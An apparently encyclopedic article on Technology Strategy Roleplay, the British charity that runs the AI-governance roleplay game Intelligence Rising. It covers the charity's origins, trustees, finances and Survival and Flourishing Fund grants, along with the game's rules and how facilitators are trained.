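# Technology Strategy Roleplay: the charity that runs Intelligence Rising

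## What is Technology Strategy Roleplay, and why was a charity set up to run Intelligence Rising?

Technology Strategy Roleplay is a small British charity that runs Intelligence Rising, a roleplay game about the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The game began in 2017 as an informal exercise among researchers at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and it remained a university project with outside helpers for five years. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered the charity on 7 November 2022 under the number 1200928. "Intelligence Rising" is also the charity's registered working name.

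In a session, teams play the leaders of governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google or Tencent, in a race to build increasingly capable AI. Each turn, they choose policies and which AI research to pursue. A facilitator then works out the consequences and narrates them. Wargamers call this format a tabletop exercise, a discussion game that is less elaborate than the full-scale wargames armed forces run over several days.

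The finishing point of the race is what the designers call radically transformative AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where most of the early work took place, defines this on its page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, as AI that could bring about practically irreversible change. The change must be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. It must also be extreme enough either to radically alter the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or to reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible.

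That definition describes effects on society without specifying what kind of machine would cause them. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) ties it to the game's technology tree, a chart of research steps that players work through. Two kinds of system at the fourth and highest level count as radically transformative. One is artificial general intelligence, which in the game means a system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is "comprehensive AI services", the researcher Eric Drexler's term for a wide range of specialised systems that together could do what a general intelligence does. The paper compares ordinary "transformative" AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine, and the radical kind with farming and the steam engine, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

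### From a three-person roleplay to a structured game

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, visited the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. Avin played through an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked there. CSER says the roleplay "did not end well" and credits Avin with the original idea for Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit all three players and date the game's initial development to 2018, so the 2017 session is better thought of as the prompt for the game than as its first version.

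Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise at CSER through free-form games. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, count more than 30 events in this period, with between 3 and 70 participants. In one Cambridge game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game's story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and a mostly contented public. Artificial general intelligence had arrived, and informed sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

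Games like this could develop in almost any direction, which was their attraction, but the designers found it hard to see patterns across them. They also needed a facilitator with a great deal of expertise. According to CSER, adding fixed roles, resources and rules made sessions more consistent, opened them to a wider range of players and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. Without that change, an organisation probably could not have grown up around the game, because it had depended so much on whoever was running it.

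A seed grant to Avin helped pay for the change. It was apparently the Long Term Future Fund award that the 2020 paper acknowledges. After the grant, the previously unnamed project became Intelligence Rising, and Avin brought in collaborators from several universities and from outside academia.

The designers produced the first complete structured version at a five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in late summer 2019. They held a second workshop there in February 2020, the same month their first paper appeared at a conference in New York. When the pandemic ruled out in-person play, the team turned to an online version, began testing it in April 2020 and kept developing it for about a year and a half. In-person games resumed in 2022. The project's first website, Intelligence Rising, now deprecated, dates from when the designers were still looking for test players. They said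 there that some knowledge of AI, international relations or game design was welcome but not essential.

### Registration and legal form

The future trustees met in October 2022 to approve the application and the governing documents, and registration followed on 7 November. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* page lists the charity as "CIO - Foundation". A CIO, or charitable incorporated organisation, is a legal person separate from the people who run it. It can own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name, and its trustees do not normally have to pay its debts themselves. A CIO deals only with the Commission, whereas a charitable company must also register with Companies House.

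A CIO can be an "association", with a wider body of voting members, as in a club, or a "foundation", where the trustees are normally the only voting members. Technology Strategy Roleplay is a foundation CIO, so a small board holds the formal power, and designers, facilitators and donors would not ordinarily have a vote unless they were also trustees. The charity's first accounts, Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), confirm that the trustees have complete control over how it uses its funds.

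### What the charity exists to do

Every charity in England and Wales has "objects", a legal statement of the purposes it exists for and may spend its money on. Technology Strategy Roleplay's objects are short, and most of their phrases matter.

The charity's main object is to advance the education of "the public in general", "particularly current and future decision makers", about "the impact and governance of transformative technologies". The charity may therefore concentrate on officials, executives and the students likely to succeed them, but in law its beneficiaries are the whole public. The registered wording does not mention artificial intelligence, Intelligence Rising or catastrophic risk, so the trustees could move to a game about biotechnology without changing the objects. However, when the trustees restated the objects in the 2024 report, they added artificial intelligence as an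 example.

The charity is to educate through "participatory workshops and other educational resources and training", which could include a film, a handbook or a course for facilitators. A second object allows it to promote research "that will inform such educational activities" and requires it to publish the useful results. A study of what players learn from the game would qualify. Forecasting AI progress would be harder to justify unless the results were used in the charity's teaching.

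The charity describes its activities much more narrowly than its charitable objects. In the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry, it states that it primarily facilitates Intelligence Rising, which it presents as a way to show key decision-makers the paths that AI capabilities and risks might take. The description mentions neither the general public nor research, although the charity ticked the register's boxes for both. The phrase about a game "meant to effectively simulate and illustrate the possible paths" is older than the charity and appears almost word for word on the deprecated website from the years of test players. The charity seems to have carried its description over from the university project.

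The purposes that CSER and the designers give are more pointed. CSER lists three functions for the game:

- to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, above all to policy teams in government and companies and to students of AI governance
- to give these audiences key lessons from research on AI governance
- to study how they think about conflict and about the medium-term future of AI

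The designers' emphasis has shifted. In 2020 Avin and colleagues wanted to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy professionals for "future social and ethical challenges". In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still had exploration as one of two purposes, but the other was now to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI, meaning dangers to whole societies or to humanity's survival. The trustees similarly write in the annual report that their workshops emphasize harms from AI that could be catastrophic if nobody governs it carefully.

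Raising awareness of a danger can be education, but it aims at a particular conclusion, and the game's design reflects this. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would come away thinking that real progress might also outrun their expectations. A sceptic could fairly object that such a game persuades as much as it teaches. In 2020 the designers wrote that they stressed the sped-up timeline in every debrief, the discussion that closes a session. By 2025 they judged, "to our chagrin", that the faster pace had turned out to be surprisingly accurate. The debrief is the better answer to the objection because it lets players discount the assumption for themselves. The accuracy was luck, since the designers had deliberately chosen a pace faster than their own estimates.

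### The transfer of the game in 2024

Registration gave the project a legal body. The charity took over running Intelligence Rising in 2022, but the people who had made the game still held the rights to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that individual contributors transferred the game's assets and intellectual property to the charity in 2024. Technology Strategy Roleplay lists the transfer, from "9 original collaborators", among its achievements for the period that ended on 5 April 2024. Together, these statements date the transfer to between January and early April 2024, fourteen to seventeen months after registration.

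Neither statement names the nine, but the 2025 paper credits nine people with designing the structured and online versions: Avin, Fox, Gruetzemacher, Eran Dror, Anders Sandberg, Lara Mani, Markus Salmela, Eran Aviram and Craig Chirouaki-Lewin. They are probably the former owners, though the only evidence is that the number matches. Neither statement gives the terms of the transfer, such as whether the contributors were paid or kept a right to use the material.

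The charity had run about 20 games by April 2024 and was training new facilitators and standardising its materials, using a game that other people owned. If the nine held the copyright jointly, English law would have required all of them to consent before anyone could license the game to a third party. After the transfer, a single owner could license the game and keep revising it, even if some of its designers lost interest or moved away. The charity had also applied to register "Intelligence Rising" as a UK trade mark, and when the trustees wrote their report they expected the application to go through by May 2024.

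### Why a separate charity?

Technology Strategy Roleplay states in the annual report that its founders set it up to take over the operations of an existing research project, which CSER had run with eight collaborators from academic centres and volunteers. Those operations moved to the charity in 2022 under Avin's stewardship. CSER adds that the charity was to oversee the tool's "ongoing development and deployment". In the 2025 paper, the designers describe the purpose slightly more broadly, as managing Intelligence Rising and the team's other efforts to create games about AI futures.

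These statements establish what the charity was for, but not why the project could not have stayed inside CSER. The founders do not appear to have addressed that choice publicly, so any answer has to be inferred from a few clues in the record.

The best of them is the paid work. The 2025 paper lists 43 games that its three senior facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Of these, 27 took place before the charity existed, and clients including university courses, training programmes and AI companies paid for 11 of the 27. The team was already selling workshops, so a body that could sign contracts, invoice clients and pay facilitators in its own name would have been useful. A university can do this too, but a research centre is an awkward base for a regular training service, particularly when many of the people who deliver it work elsewhere.

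The make-up of the team suggests the same explanation. The designers came from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University in Kansas, and some had no academic post, so no single university was the obvious owner of what they had made. This can only be part of the explanation, though, since the team had worked across institutions for years without a legal body of its own.

The charity can claim Gift Aid, which adds basic-rate tax to gifts from British taxpayers, and this may have been a reason to found a charity instead of a company. It wasn't a reason to leave CSER, because the University of Cambridge can claim Gift Aid too.

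The project kept its ties with Cambridge. When the trustees approved the annual report in June 2024, two of the three, including Avin, held full-time posts at CSER. On its page about the game, CSER still invites organisations to get in touch about running an exercise.

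## Who governs and staffs the charity, and where does its money come from?

Technology Strategy Roleplay is governed by three trustees, Shahar Avin, Peter Glenday and Jessica Bland. They took office on 7 October 2022, a month before the Charity Commission registered the charity, and were still the only trustees when its figures for the year to April 2025 appeared. The regulator generally advises charities to have at least three trustees, so a single resignation would leave the board below the recommended minimum.

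Avin is also one of the game's three senior facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Avin as a senior research associate at CSER and at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge research centre. They thank Bland and Glenday, along with 13 other people, for helping the team "in game design, operations, or in any other capacity". That wording could cover work as a trustee, so it doesn't show that either of them helped design the game.

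In June 2024, two of the three trustees worked at CSER, a Cambridge centre, and together they could outvote the third. This is fairly common when a charity grows out of a research project, but it leaves the board closer to the game's academic home than the charity's separate legal form might suggest.

### What the trustees decide

The Commission describes trustees as the people responsible for "controlling the work, management and administration of the charity". In a charity of this size, that covers most important decisions, including the budget, whom to hire, what to charge for a workshop, when to run one for free, and whether to accept a grant on the donor's terms. Trustees can delegate the daily work, but they remain responsible for it.

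The Charity Commission records that no trustee received any remuneration, payments or benefits from the charity in its first accounting period. This matters most for Avin, because facilitators normally earn a fee when a client pays. The 2025 paper lists one game that Avin ran for a paying client after the charity registered, for a British insurance company in October 2023. If the charity collected the money for that session, Avin presumably ran it without taking a fee, which would fit the paper's remark that facilitators often chose to run paid games pro bono.

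The charity has told the regulator that it has policies on internal financial controls, the investment of its funds, trustees' conflicts of interest and trustees' expenses. It probably needs the conflicts policy most, because the people around the game combine so many roles. It listed no policy on reserves, the money a charity keeps back for when income falls. That omission was minor in 2024, but it matters more now that the charity has built up a sizeable surplus.

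### Volunteers, facilitators and staff

Much less is public about who does the work. The register entry for the first period shows two volunteers and no employee with total benefits above £60,000, but it gives no number of employees. That would fit a charity that hires freelancers, although the trustees may have left the box empty. The register does not name any charity's employees.

The facilitators are the only people clearly recorded as earning money from the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that facilitators received a fixed rate, which they do not disclose, for games with paying clients. They declare this as a competing interest because the paper's three senior facilitators are also its authors. Because the rate was fixed, a facilitator presumably earned no more from an insurance company than from a university course. Receiving this rate does not make a facilitator an employee,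 and two of the three, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, had posts at other organisations.

The acknowledgements cover everyone who helped over the years, including some who worked on the design well before the charity existed, so they can't be used as a staff list either.

There are, however, indirect signs of a working organisation. The charity spent about £18,300 a month in the year to April 2025, enough to pay three or perhaps four full-time people if it spent little on anything else. In June 2026 it also sent experts to a session at the SXSW London festival, *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), alongside speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They presented Science 2030, a roleplaying simulation about how AI might change science over five years. The organisers did not name the speakers in advance, so the event shows that the charity had people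 working on a second game, but not who they were or whether it paid them.

### Income, spending and surplus

The charity has published figures for two periods. The figures for the first come from the official register, and those for the second come from Open Charities, a website that republishes Charity Commission data. The first period ran for 17 months, from registration to 5 April 2024, so the monthly figures give a fairer comparison.

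| | 7 November 2022 to 5 April 2024 | 6 April 2024 to 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 months | 12 months |
| Income | £231,685 | £306,497 |
| Spending | £192,548 | £220,105 |
| Surplus | £39,137 | £86,392 |
| Income per month | £13,629 | £25,541 |
| Spending per month | £11,326 | £18,342 |

Average monthly income rose by 87% and average monthly spending by 62%. Total income grew by only about a third because the later period was shorter. The charity was growing quickly, but it was raising money faster than it could, or chose to, spend it.

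The two surpluses add up to £125,529. A newly registered charity starts with nothing, so Technology Strategy Roleplay should have had close to that amount in hand in April 2025, enough for nearly seven months of spending at that year's rate. Many small charities would consider that a sensible reserve. Some of the money may already have been intended for specific work, since a grant that arrives in March for the following year's work adds to the surplus for the year in which it arrives.

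The charity's income also crossed £250,000 in the year to April 2025. Above that threshold, a charity of its legal form had to prepare full accruals accounts, which match income and costs to the period they belong to, and have a professionally qualified examiner review them. An audit was compulsory only at a much higher income. The next accounts, for the year to April 2026, are due in early February 2027. The charity filed its first set in August 2024, about six months before the deadline.

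### How much comes from workshops?

The charity earns money by selling workshops and raises it through grants and gifts, but the headline figures do not separate earned income from donated income. The register shows no income from government grants or contracts for the first period. It also shows no trading subsidiary, the separate company through which some charities run their commercial activities.

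There is no public price list. CSER invites organisations to ask for a quote and offers to tailor an exercise to their needs, so the price may vary with the client and the preparation required.

The best evidence on fees is the record of 43 games in the 2025 paper, though its summary contains a small error. It describes five conference games as unpaid and the other 38 as "22 paid workshops" and 17 free ones, which add up to 39. The same numbers appear in the 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the error was not corrected in the journal version.

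The game-by-game list in the paper's appendix resolves it. One of the five conference games, in the United States in March 2023, did have a paying client. The authors counted it among the paid games and also among the conferences. The correct split is:

| | Paid | Free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other groups | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| All games | 22 | 21 | 43 |

The total supports the paper's statement that about half the games were unpaid, but the paid share rose over time. Clients paid for 41% of games before registration and 69% (11 of 16) after it.

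The sample is small and excludes games that used a policy tree, a chart of possible AI policies that the designers introduced in 2023. The list also covers only the three senior facilitators, although the team was recruiting others. The newer games could have been more or less commercial than the older ones.

All seven university courses on the list paid for their games, while two of the four sessions for AI companies were free, so ability to pay does not seem to have decided who was charged. The paper does not explain how the team chose. A free session for an AI company could have been a reasonable use of charitable money if it reached people who make important decisions about the technology, but it left donors or the facilitators to bear a cost that the company could easily have met.

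Fees alone are unlikely to account for the charity's income. By April 2024 it had run about 20 games, at least four of them free. Even if clients had paid for every game, the average fee would have had to exceed £11,500 to produce the £231,685 that the charity received, which is a high price for an exercise that typically lasts about four hours. Grants and gifts must have supplied a substantial part of the total, unless a few clients paid very large sums or the charity sold services other than workshops.

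Commissions to design new games could become another source of income. Science 2030 may have been one, since a technology company and a government research funder helped to present it. However, SXSW London does not say who paid for the game, and the partners may have contributed only their time.

### Early grants and individual gifts

The project received donations before it became a legal entity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, paid for the initial research behind their paper, and that a donation from an individual, Ramana Kumar, paid for later work. They don't disclose either amount.

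These gifts supported research on the game, but there is not enough evidence to count them as part of the charity's income. If the fund's contribution was Avin's seed grant, it arrived about three years before the charity was registered and could not appear in its accounts. Kumar's donation came later and may have gone to the charity, but the paper describes only what the donation paid for.

A 2026 feature documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, and its makers are raising money for screenings and wargames for political leaders. Their appeal is easy to confuse with the charity's, but it directs donations to the Creative Visions Foundation and does not mention Technology Strategy Roleplay. The film also features a different wargame, which SXSW London credits to Marc Warner, who is not listed among the designers of the charity's game. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and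 the charity's largest publicly identified donor, appears in the film.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's support comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, many of which fund work on AI risk. He also co-founded CSER, the game's academic home, long before the charity existed.

The fund chooses grants by a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Assessors, known as recommenders, study the applications and use a curve to state how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Economists call this curve a marginal utility function. A recommender might think the first $50,000 would keep a project running, the next $100,000 would be useful, and anything beyond that would achieve little. The recommenders discuss their views and revise their curves during the round.

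The donor also draws curves, but these show how far to trust each recommender with more money. Software combines the two sets, simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders, and calculates what each organisation would receive. An applicant can therefore do well by strongly persuading one recommender, even if the others are indifferent. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts in that round.

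Twelve recommenders took part in 2024: six in a main track, three in a "Freedom" track and three in a "Fairness" track. The fund created an artificial thirteenth recommender by averaging the curves of the others. Technology Strategy Roleplay received a recommendation of $9,000, all of it from the Freedom track.

By then the charity had already received a Speculation Grant of $49,256. The fund arranges these faster awards before the main round, and this one also guaranteed that the application would be considered in all three tracks. Recipients whose later recommendation was lower kept the full grant, and the charity was one of seven such organisations. The fund's list of grants therefore shows $49,256 for 2024 instead of $9,000.

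The small recommendation suggests that most of the recommenders, who were ranking the charity against dozens of other applicants for a limited budget, saw better uses for the next dollar. They may still have thought the game was worth something. The charity ranked low enough that an extra $5 million in the budget would have brought it nothing more, while an extra $10 million would have brought it $30,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024).

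The charity's basic request was probably no more than about $300,000. The fund published these additional amounts only if they were at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's basic request, and $30,000 could qualify only under the 10% rule.

The Speculation Grant was worth about £38,000 at the exchange rates of the time. If it reached the charity in the year to April 2025, as the dates suggest, it made up about an eighth of that year's income. The remaining £268,000 or so must have come from workshop fees, other grants and gifts, so the charity did not depend on Tallinn's grant.

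### The 2026 recommendation

Technology Strategy Roleplay is not on the fund's list for 2025. The charity may have applied unsuccessfully or not applied at all.

In 2026 the fund recommended $523,000 for the charity's general support, more than ten times the amount listed for 2024. The entire recommendation is from Tallinn, although Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had joined him as a donor by then and shared the cost of many of that year's grants.

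At about $1.33 to the pound, the sum is roughly £390,000. That is over a quarter more than the charity's income in the year to April 2025, and enough to cover about 21 months of spending at that year's rate. The money is for general support, so the trustees can decide how to spend it. The fund's list doesn't include a reason for the change since 2024. The recommenders may have become more impressed by the game, or the charity may have presented a more ambitious plan. Either way, the money would make the charity much more dependent on a single donor.

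In 2024 the fund named the charity itself as the recipient, but in 2026 it also changed the route, naming Transformative Futures Foresight Institute, Inc. as the body through which the money is to reach the charity. Such arrangements are routine. On the same list, for example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience receives its support through Founders Pledge. They may help a charity outside the United States because American donors generally get a tax deduction only for gifts to American charities.

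The recipient's name closely resembles that of the Transformative Futures Institute, an American organisation whose executive director in 2025 was Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's designers and senior facilitators. They may well be the legal and public names of the same body, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, and the fund does not explain the connection. If they are the same, a close collaborator would be handling money meant for the charity, and the trustees would need a clear agreement about who controls the money and how much the intermediary may keep for its costs.

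A recommended grant may also go unpaid. In its 2024 announcement, the fund warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or time-consuming for the donor to complete. The Speculation Grants in that round are more certain, because the fund described them as already distributed. The most direct confirmation of the $523,000 would be a matching sum in the charity's accounts, probably those for the year to April 2027, which are not due until early 2028. Even then the full amount might not appear, because the American body could pay it in instalments or spend part of it directly on the charity's behalf.

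## How does the charity run the game online and in person, and how are facilitators prepared?

A standard session of Intelligence Rising lasts about four hours, including the introduction and closing summary, and has four to twelve players. They form four teams, two representing leading governments and two representing leading technology companies, and play through ten to fourteen years of history in two-year rounds. These figures come from CSER.

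The usual teams are the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet (Google's parent company). Some games have used Microsoft or Baidu instead. By 2025 the companies could also be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and larger groups could have an extra company, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report that draws on an interview with Ross Gruetzemacher. A team usually has two or three members, who might play a president and an AI adviser, or a chief executive and senior managers.

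The game has only four teams, so everyone else, from the European Union to voters, comes into the story mainly through the facilitator. The designers tried including other actors in the early free-form games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had little to do and seldom affected the outcome.

Players need no special knowledge. EA Toronto, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, said so when it advertised a session to its members, but it recommended an optional one-hour preparatory meeting a week before the game.

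The game's length is harder to change. A shortened version takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had put a lot of time into a shorter game "and it just doesn't work". This may be because each round takes about half an hour, so four to six rounds take two to three hours, plus time to explain the rules and discuss the result. Cutting a round also removes two years from the story, and the most powerful technology arrives at the end.

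### The rules

Each team has four resources, which grow or shrink during the game:

- **Hard power** is military strength, for use against other teams.
- **Soft power** lets a team shape public opinion, attract talent, influence events and make laws.
- **Cyber power** serves for hacking other teams and for defence against their hackers.
- **Budget** pays for researchers and for improvements to the other three powers.

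In every round, a team chooses two policy actions, which players describe in their own words instead of picking from a menu. For example, a government might propose a treaty, or a company might poach a rival's researchers. Teams have to set priorities, because a government that uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety.

Teams can negotiate before they decide, but they commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together. A team may keep one of its two actions secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately, according to Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players.

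To add luck, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, so the chance of at least one success with three dice is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A team's powers also influence the result, but the slides give no formula for converting power into dice or for how many successes an action needs.

Separately from its two actions, each team must assign all its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects on the technology tree. It can hide this research from the other teams too. Basic research unlocks products, other capabilities and the next level of the tree. The slides show three sample cards from the first level: "General Language Model", a research paper that earns a team one extra point of talent; "Prompt Continuation", a product worth a point of budget; and "Automated Propaganda", a capability worth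 a point of soft power. Successful research thus increases a team's capacity for more research, which gives the leading teams a reason to speed up.

The tree also contains safety research, which creates the game's central trade-off because researchers who work on safety are not advancing the team towards the next level. A company that pays for safety without help may fall behind, so it has a reason to persuade the governments to share the cost.

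A team can win by safely developing radically transformative AI, or by building up one of its four powers until it is three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn, which gives its rivals one chance to respond. Everyone loses if a shared measure of global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

The second collective loss makes a close race especially dangerous. When several teams reach the final technology in the same turn, each rolls separately for safety, and if any roll fails, everyone loses. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70% chance of being safe. The chance of a good outcome is then 70% with one system, 49% with two, and 34% with three. Agreeing to build one system together would therefore improve the odds even without more safety research.

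Facilitators can use an optional rule for agreements. After the teams sign an AI treaty, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the signatories put more effort into verification.

The remaining element is "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI applications that the designers wrote in advance and that players can reduce through their actions. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and produce concerns for governments to deal with, unless governments regulate or plan ahead. This view of technology policy is contestable, but players meet it as a rule of the game rather than as an argument they could dispute.

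### One turn, as an illustration

The moves and dice rolls in this opening round are invented, but they follow the published rules and use the sample cards.

The four teams withdraw to their "headquarters" for ten minutes to get into character and plan. Alphabet assigns all its researchers to the General Language Model. It publicly spends money on recruitment and secretly strengthens its defences against hackers. The United States publicly announces visas for AI researchers and offers Alphabet a large contract in return for access to its safety tests. China publicly proposes international talks on AI safety while secretly ordering its hackers to copy Alphabet's research. Tencent hires engineers, signs a partnership with the Chinese government and puts its researchers on a different project.

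The facilitator now resolves everything at once. For the Chinese operation, the facilitator rolls three dice and gets a 2, a 4 and a 5, which is one success. But Alphabet has just improved its defences, so the facilitator has to decide how much they limit that success. The facilitator could reasonably rule that the hackers obtained Alphabet's research plans but not the model. China learns this in private. Alphabet may learn nothing, or may hear of a suspicious intrusion with no known culprit.

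Alphabet's research succeeds, so it gains a point of talent and can now pursue Prompt Continuation and Automated Propaganda. The facilitator announces the breakthrough as world news and moves the date forward by two years. If anyone later develops the propaganda tool, the facilitator might introduce disinformation as a concern. The American team would then have to decide whether to use one of its two actions on it, while China is still asking for talks and Alphabet is asking for lighter regulation.

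### Five versions and the move online

CSER counts five versions of the game. Two are role-plays, one online and one around a table, and a third is a board game for teaching. The other two are free-form, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

The rules above are mostly those of the online version from the pandemic years. Players shared the game materials in Google Slides and talked through Discord, a chat service with text, voice and video channels. While making this version, the designers also added the concerns and formalised the conditions for winning and for collective loss.

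The designers also made the technology tree, a chart of how one advance depends on another, simpler than in the first tabletop version. The online tree has two lanes, each with rising levels. One covers language and "world-modelling", an AI system's ability to represent how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. The designers wanted the simpler game to stay focused on its main lessons and to be easier to evaluate.

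When in-person sessions resumed in 2022, the team kept the online rules and materials. Players sat together but opened the game on laptops or phones. Some later sessions relied more on physical pieces. In 2025, Axios described people around a table covered with cards and dice.

The facilitators noticed that players paid more attention in person and were more likely to turn to their email when playing online. In-person players also had more creative ideas, which the facilitators attributed to debate among teammates that was hard to reproduce in video calls. The facilitators found in-person games easier to follow, because an online game splits into parallel video chats and private messages that no one can watch all at once.

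These are impressions from people who ran both kinds of game, not measurements, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not analyse the two formats separately. They judged that the format did not directly affect the stories that emerged. That seems slightly inconsistent with the remark about creativity, since the players' actions make up most of the story. The formats may have differed more in the detail of players' plans than in how games ended.

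### The policy tree and a second game

In 2023 the designers added the policy tree, which reflects the growing body of research on how to govern frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day). Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a significant change to the design but do not explain how players use it.

The tree may have been a response to a weakness in the open-ended rules, under which players on government teams often struggled to think of inventive or effective regulation. A chart of real proposals would give them somewhere to start. It could also make sessions more useful for officials by teaching them about the policies under discussion. Players might lose some freedom, though, if they came to treat the tree as a complete list of what governments can do.

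The charity's newer game, Science 2030, applies the same approach to a narrower subject. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind wanted to design a game with the charity and chose science partly because progress depends on policymakers, funders, academics and company laboratories, whose incentives and timetables often conflict. A roleplay needs such conflicts so that players have something to negotiate.

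Science 2030 seems to be a substantial part of the charity's current work. A job listing for a part-time *Senior Events Associate* includes helping to deliver the exercise with Google DeepMind in several countries, coordinating other international tabletop exercises, and finding participants. Someone able to work more hours would also match facilitators to clients. The listing's description is AI-generated, so its exact wording may be unreliable, but it suggests that the charity now runs events as a regular operation.

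### Who has booked sessions

Existing groups arranged most of the 43 games on the senior facilitators' list, which runs from 2020 to 2024.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-profit organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
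| Other | 3 |
| Conferences | 5 |

Government departments do not have their own category, although half the teams in the game represent governments. Brammer and colleagues report that some participants have come from governments, but most of the people who booked sessions in this period were students, trainees and researchers. In 2025 Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

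Twenty-one of the games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden and one each in France and Singapore. The remaining eight were fully remote. No game took place in China, so the portrayal of Chinese leaders may have depended heavily on how outsiders imagine them.

The online version could have reached people anywhere, but groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, so bookings tended to come from people already interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

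All five conference games were at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk. These games had 20 to 60 players, most of them strangers to one another. Booked sessions had 4 to 20, usually 8 to 12.

Brammer and colleagues put total participants at more than 250, which looks low because the 43 games would have had 252 players even if each had drawn the smallest attendance for its type. The authors may have chosen a cautious round number or counted only games since the charity's registration.

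### Why facilitation is difficult

A facilitator of Intelligence Rising has minutes to decide the outcome of almost any action a government or company might take. The game covers speculative AI research, technology companies' business strategy and relations between great powers, and few people know all three well.

Nationalisation shows how much depends on the facilitator. If the American team tries to take over an AI company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power between the government and the company to represent a legal challenge. Facilitators generally treat nationalisation as easier for China. Each ruling is a small political forecast, and it can determine who controls the most powerful AI in the game.

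Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that facilitators sometimes ruled differently on nationalisation and on how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The differences over safety matter more, because safety determines whether everyone loses. Two groups could make the same choices and get the same dice rolls, but reach different endings because they had different facilitators.

The three senior facilitators brought different kinds of expertise:

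| | Doctorate | First game | Games, September 2020 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | History and philosophy of science | 2017 | 20 |
| James Fox | Computer science | 2020 | 19 |
| Ross Gruetzemacher | Management information systems, with a dissertation on forecasting transformative AI | 2019 | 15 |

The last column adds up to more than 43 because they ran some games together. As designers of the game, all three acknowledge that they may have steered its stories, knowingly or not.

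Military and policy wargamers sometimes deal with this problem by appointing a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge the players' actions. This can reassure players who doubt the organiser's objectivity. A single facilitator is cheaper and quicker, and a panel of umpires would hardly be practical for a four-hour workshop with ten people. But players then have to trust one person's view of the world.

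### How facilitators learn the job

Until 2023 the team was so small that its facilitators could learn mainly by designing and running the game. They discussed their sessions and made small changes to the materials and rules. New facilitators came through the existing ones' professional networks, which the team admits limited their diversity. The number of facilitators has been growing since 2023.

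The charity also invites people more publicly to offer their time, through an undated online form titled *Contributor Expression of Interest for Intelligence Rising*. Applicants choose from time bands ranging from 3–5 hours a week to more than 20. The charity asks for a CV or LinkedIn profile, where applicants live and travel, and whether they have played one of its games before, though it does not say they must have.

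The form confirms that the charity trains facilitators and approves them before they earn a fee. The training is unpaid, which may discourage people who cannot spare the time. There appears to be no public description of how long the training lasts, what it covers, what qualifications applicants need or how the charity decides that someone is ready.

After a game, facilitators fill in a form that the team uses to develop the game and train facilitators. They record the date, the place, the kind of group and any changes to the format, then describe what happened in four stages, from early in the game to the end. They also rank eleven themes by prominence, including international agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers.

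A full set of completed forms would help newcomers see how experienced facilitators had handled dozens of unexpected moves. However, the senior facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games (40%) and rarely looked at one another's reports. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a similar report for the client.

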